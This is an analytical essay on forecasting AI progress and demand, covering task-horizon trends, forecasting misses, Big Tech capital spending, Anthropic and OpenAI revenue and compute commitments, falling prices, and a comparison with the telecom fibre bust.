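For thirty years the formula slightly underestimated the world's population, so a check in 1990 would have suggested that it was, if anything, too cautious. But the growth rate had peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and then fallen as families had fewer children, while the formula required it to rise to 2.7% by 1990. The break was visible in the growth rate more than twenty years before it showed in the total. When the date arrived, the world had about 8.3 billion people.

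For AI, the equivalent check is whether each doubling takes less time than the last. METR's task set stopped giving reliable values in spring 2026, just as that question became important.

### Forecasts that were too low

Cautious forecasters have a poor record on AI as well. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, including experts in fields such as AI and "superforecasters", people with outstanding results in earlier forecasting contests. The institute later checked their predictions on four measures of AI progress. On average, the superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and the AI experts 24.6%.

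The largest miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The median superforecaster expected an AI system to win a gold medal in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. Superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. One burst of progress in language models caused all four misses, so they are not independent evidence. But the experts, who knew the subject, also greatly underestimated the progress.

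People who followed METR's chart closely made better forecasts, but these were still too low. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours for the best model at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be under about 15 hours. The long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised it in case growth had sped up. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. By May, with more than seven months of the year left, the estimate for Mythos Preview had passed 15 hours.

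Forecasts of how much AI would speed up its own development also appear to have been too low. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. Greenblatt, who had considered a jump in 2025 that did not happen, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate was about 2 times.

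## AI demand and spending: what is being built on the growth forecasts

Companies are building data centres on the assumption that customers will buy far more AI in 2028 than they do now, and some have signed contracts that run into the 2040s. Errors in these forecasts of AI spending would therefore cost more than errors in forecasts of task length, on which few people have spent money directly.

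Four American companies do much of the building. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects their plans for capital spending, which is money spent on lasting assets such as buildings and servers. The figures are in billions of dollars, and the January figure for Microsoft is an estimate.

| | 2026 plan in January | In July | In October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
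| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The total was already about $725 billion after first-quarter results, so it has hardly moved since the spring. Microsoft cut its figure in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. In the third quarter, the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. Bank of America's estimate for the large cloud companies is as high as $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

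OpenAI mostly rents its computing power, and its projected bill has grown during the year. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that the company gave investors the lower figure in February and the higher one in July. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, gives a July figure of $750 billion for spending up to 2030. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, added up the deals OpenAI had disclosed, the largest of them with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, and got $614 billion by 2030 if every contract goes ahead on schedule, according to ITHome's *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. The rest of the $856 billion may be spending OpenAI expects but has not yet contracted for.

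Anthropic's commitments are better documented, because it sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to disclose them. They came to $900.9 billion, almost all for computing. Anthropic expects about half, $451.6 billion, to fall due before the end of 2030, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports a further $150–175 billion in agreements without fixed amounts.

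### Anthropic's revenue, quarter by quarter

Revenue is the strongest evidence of demand, because customers have paid. The table uses press reports of the figures in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and its amendments. Figures for four of the quarters are calculated from half-year and full-year totals and growth rates. The last column shows how much revenue would grow in a year at each quarter's growth rate.

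| Quarter | Revenue ($ million) | Growth on the quarter before | Growth over a year at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last of 2024 | 197 | | |
| First of 2025 | 376 | 91% | 13-fold |
| Second of 2025 | 787 | 109% | 19-fold |
| Third of 2025 | 1,382 | 76% | 10-fold |
| Last of 2025 | 2,040 | 48% | 4.7-fold |
| First of 2026 | 4,731 | 132% | 29-fold |
| Second of 2026 | 11,555 | 144% | 36-fold |
| Third of 2026 | 16,956 | 47% | 4.6-fold |

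Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12.3 times that of a year earlier, an average doubling time of 101 days. The telecoms industry once claimed almost exactly this rate for internet traffic. Anthropic's figure is much better evidence because it comes from company accounts, but growth had slowed by the third quarter, when revenue was taking 5.4 months to double.

The slowdown does not show where growth will go next. Growth had also fallen at the end of 2025, to 48%. Carrying that rate forward would have given a forecast of $4.4 billion for the second quarter of 2026, but the actual figure was 2.6 times as high. Carrying the second-quarter rate forward would then have overestimated the next quarter by 66%.

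Anthropic also publishes a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. It rose 14% in October, from $71 billion to $81 billion. At that pace it would grow about 48% in a quarter, so growth had neither recovered nor slowed further.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) sets out two possibilities. Either revenue keeps growing exponentially and easily pays for the computing Anthropic has ordered, or demand for its products is nearing saturation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the weak quarter on stronger competing models, mentions claims that people use AI less in the summer, and expects growth to pick up. The investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, projected next-year revenue of about $82 billion by assuming the third-quarter slowdown would continue, and $193 billion using the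 slowest of eight growth rates it measured in the filing.

A more useful question is how much growth the commitments require.

1. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of the commitments falls due in the year to September 2027. That leaves about $381 billion for the next three and a quarter years, or $117 billion a year.
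2. In the first half of 2026, computing took 55% of Anthropic's revenue. To keep it at that share, revenue would have to average about $213 billion a year.
3. Starting from a run rate of $81 billion in October 2026, revenue would have to grow about 43% a year.

Anthropic therefore needs to grow about as much each year as it did in the third quarter of 2026. That is far below the tenfold yearly growth that carriers once planned on, but it would still take Anthropic to a run rate of about $360 billion by the end of 2030, three times what Google's cloud business earns now. If growth fell to 20% a year, the commitments would take about 90% of revenue. Mowshowitz also expects Anthropic to need more computing power than it has ordered, which would require faster growth.

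### OpenAI's revenue and the other measures

OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. It had forecast revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, according to Denar's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*, which cites Bloomberg. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report by The Information, based on unnamed sources, that the company expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027 and cash burn of $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. Axios, also citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in late September, up from just over $40 billion in an August report. A jump that large in six weeks suggests that the two figures may not measure the same thing.

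The $350 billion figure circulating for OpenAI's 2030 revenue comes from the news digest BriefTea's *OpenAI projects $278 billion in spending by 2030*, a weak source whose headline mislabels the projected loss of cash as "spending". Shilov (2026), in *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*, describes a tenfold rise in revenue, which is consistent with that figure. If revenue grew at a steady rate from $105 billion in 2027 to $350 billion in 2030, the total for 2026 to 2030 would be about $880 billion. That is barely more than the $856 billion that OpenAI expects to spend on computing, before it pays any staff. If revenue grew 25% a year after 2027, the total would be only $640 billion.

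Some demand for AI has grown faster than planned. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that the company had planned for tenfold yearly growth but had grown at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter, according to the French technology site Clubic. The revenue in the company's filing implies a 29-fold rate, perhaps because Amodei compared single months. Because growth exceeded the plan, Anthropic had reserved too little computing power. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones.

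Google's cloud revenue also beat analysts' expectations, more than doubling to $30.7 billion in the third quarter. The businesses that pay for much of the construction did worse. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Google's search revenue grew 12%, when analysts expected 15%. Amazon's advertising revenue also grew 12%, below expectations.

Token counts measure the amount of text and other data that models process. Google reported 9.7 trillion tokens a month in spring 2024, 480 trillion a year later and over 1.3 quadrillion in October 2025. In October 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cited almost 32 billion tokens a minute, four times as many as a year earlier, according to Ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*.

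These figures can't belong to the same series. Thirty-two billion tokens a minute is about 1.4 quadrillion a month, hardly more than Google had announced a year before. If that followed fourfold growth, the earlier level was about 350 trillion a month, roughly a quarter of the total for October 2025. The newer figure probably covers only what outside customers send to Google's models. Joining the two figures would therefore make it look as if growth had stopped, and applying the fourfold rate to all of Google's AI use would mean extrapolating from a part of it. Token counts are also a poor measure of value, since a model that reasons at length uses many more tokens for the same answer.

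The number of AI users is limited by the world's population. Pichai said that Google's Gemini had reached a billion users. Google has usually counted monthly users of Gemini, while OpenAI has usually counted weekly users of ChatGPT, and monthly counts are larger. By either measure, a billion users can double only three times before reaching the limit. After that, growth has to come from each person using more, as it did on the internet.

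AI use by companies has grown more slowly than any of these. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI, measured by the same Census Bureau survey question, had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, an annual rate of about 35%. The survey counts a firm that uses a chatbot once the same as one that runs its whole software department on AI.

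| Figure | What it counts | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2023 to 2025 | Sales | The company's yearly accounts, which US rules require auditors to check |
| Anthropic's revenue, 2026 | Sales | The company's unaudited accounts |
| Anthropic's run rate | Recent sales scaled up to a year | The company, in its share filing |
| OpenAI's revenue and cash burn | Sales and spending, partly forecast | Mostly unnamed sources |
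| Google's tokens and users | Use, paid and unpaid | The company's statements |
| Share of US firms using AI | Firms that answer yes | A government survey |
| Capital spending so far | Construction and equipment | The companies' quarterly accounts |
| Capital spending still to come | Plans | The companies' forecasts |

### Falling prices

Spending on AI, like the electricity that computers use, is the product of two fast-changing quantities, in this case the number of tasks and the cost of each one. Suppose customers run a million tasks at $1 each. If usage grows tenfold while the cost per task falls to 20 cents, their spending, and so the supplier's revenue, only doubles, from $1 million to $2 million. The table gives the change in spending for other combinations.

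| Growth in use | Cost per task falls 3-fold | Falls 5-fold | Falls 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.3-fold | 0.8-fold | 0.4-fold |
| 10-fold | 3.3-fold | 2-fold | unchanged |
| 20-fold | 6.7-fold | 4-fold | 2-fold |

Estimates of how fast the cost falls differ widely. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price of matching a given level of performance on a test had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the level, with a median of 50-fold. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found a fall of about 5-fold to 10-fold a year. If use grew tenfold in a year, spending would double with a 5-fold price drop, stay the same with a 10-fold drop, and fall by four-fifths with a 50-fold drop.

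Both estimates are for a fixed level of performance, but many customers switch to better models when they come out and give them longer tasks, so the price they pay falls much more slowly. At Anthropic, for example, price cuts on new models and negotiated discounts took about $600 million off third-quarter revenue, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Without them revenue would have been about $17.6 billion, so the reduction was 3.4%, or 13% over a year at the same pace.

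That could change if newer models stopped being worth a premium, because customers would then keep buying the same level of performance as its price fell. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to cut the prices of some models. Meta, whose Muse models cost a lot to run, expects to make them more than ten times as efficient within a year. Use would then have to grow more than tenfold for Muse to need more computing power than it does now.

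### The comparison with fibre

The claim about internet traffic was a capacity figure that people mistook for a usage figure. AI companies publish both kinds. Revenue measures use, while spending commitments are plans for capacity, although they can look like demand to the supplier. Rijo reports that Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud rose to $121.3 billion. Google can treat that as an order and build for it, but Anthropic based the commitment on its own revenue forecast, so adding Google's plans to Anthropic's would count the same forecast twice.

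Suppliers also finance their customers. According to Observer, Anthropic arranged a $26 billion private sale of shares to business partners that include Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom. That sum is more than a third of what Anthropic must pay for computing and other commitments in the following year. A supplier that buys shares in its customer is partly funding that customer's purchases from it. This doesn't make Anthropic's revenue false, since most of its sales are to other companies.

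As in the 1990s, the sellers publish the figures. The main difference is that Anthropic's are in a filing that it is legally answerable for, whereas UUNET's growth rate first appeared in another company's white paper. The filing also contains reasons for caution that no carrier offered in 1998. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that five customers brought in about a quarter of revenue over nine months and that many customers could leave at any time. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. Mint thinks these customers probably include other AI laboratories training their models on Anthropic's answers, a kind of demand that depends on the boom.

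AI equipment ages much faster than fibre. A carrier could leave a cable unused for ten years and then put it into service with better equipment. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years. The other 35% went on data centres, with lives of seven to 40 years. If all four companies divide their spending in this way, about $475 billion of the 2026 total will go on equipment that loses $79 billion in value each year. If the equipment is useful for only three years, the loss is $158 billion a year.

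If chips keep improving at the rate Epoch AI estimates, a dollar will buy 11 times as much computing power in six years. Servers left idle until demand arrived would therefore be worth little by then. A surplus of chips would end sooner than the fibre glut did but leave less for later users, though the buildings and power connections would last.

The comparison has changed most on debt during 2026. The carriers borrowed to build, and several went bankrupt. The four large companies at first paid for construction out of their enormous profits. In the first nine months of 2025 they spent $257 billion of the $402 billion that their operations brought in, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). In the same months of 2026 they spent $497 billion of $498 billion. Alphabet and Meta stopped buying back their own shares. The four companies need outside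 money if spending is to keep growing faster than income, and together with Oracle they issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

Leases add obligations that don't yet count as debt. Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that the same five companies have promised to spend more than $3 trillion in the coming years, including about $1.3 trillion on leases that have not started. Some of Meta's leases run for up to 30 years. The $3 trillion total includes some spending unrelated to data centres, such as content licences, and the companies don't all report their commitments in the same way.

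The smaller companies that rent out computing power are more exposed. Anthropic warned investors that some of its suppliers depend on outside financing, and that without it "contracted capacity may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" (The Business Times, *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*, 2026). Moerdler sees little short-term danger for the large cloud companies, but he worries about specialised suppliers that borrow at high rates and need customers to keep renting after the shortage of computing power ends. The merchant generators that overbuilt power plants around 2000 were in a similar position.

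Anthropic owed only $6.2 billion at the end of September, but its risk is in its contracts. The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, reported that Anthropic's cloud agreements came to around $450 billion over seven to ten years and that it could not cancel most of them. Exceptions include a lease from SpaceX that Anthropic can end from 2027 with 90 days' notice. Many of its customers have made no commitment to future spending.

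### Whether the telecom crash will repeat

People who expect a repeat point to the spending, the borrowing and the forecasts that justify them. In October 2026 investors sold AI and technology shares worldwide because they doubted that data centres would pay off quickly, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Estimates of Anthropic's value fell from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, and it later sold shares at a valuation of a little over $1 trillion. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI claims, said there was not "a chance in hell" that the company would meet its projections. Mowshowitz replied that he would bet against anyone that sure.

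Their opponents answer that AI companies have customers now, while the carriers were building for traffic that never arrived. By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion of it in cash and short-term investments, so its growth had used little of its investors' money. They also point to full data centres and shortages of memory chips and electricity. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply".

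The shortages are real, but they can't settle the argument, because a shortage means only that customers want more than suppliers can deliver at the current price. If that price is below cost, the subsidy creates some of the demand. If OpenAI really burned $45 billion in a year with revenue of $35 billion, it would be subsidizing demand on a large scale, though part of that money goes to training future models rather than serving customers.

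Late deliveries can also cause a shortage, as they did for Microsoft. Customers who fear a shortage order early and order more than they need, as some data-centre developers do with grid connections. Each company's caution is sensible, but their total orders then partly reflect their fear of running out.

Telecom carriers were also short of lines in 1997, but five years later most of their fibre was unused. Most of the capacity that could create a surplus of computing power is still under construction or on order, so some data centres could be empty in 2029 even though they are full in 2026.

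A shortage of capacity is not evidence of a bubble either. Carriers in 2001 had lines they couldn't sell, and nobody has shown idle capacity on that scale in AI. Anthropic's commitments would become unaffordable only if its revenue grew far more slowly than it ever has. Predicting a crash therefore requires forecasting how soon that growth will slow, and the revenue record so far is too short and uneven to support such a forecast.

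A drop in the price of short-term computing power would be an early sign of excess capacity. In a shortage, a customer who needs chips next month pays more than one who signs for several years, as Anthropic did in the third quarter. If suppliers have capacity left over, they will cut the short-term price first, because an idle server earns nothing and loses value every month. Transmission prices gave carriers a similar signal, but only after most of the cable was in the ground.
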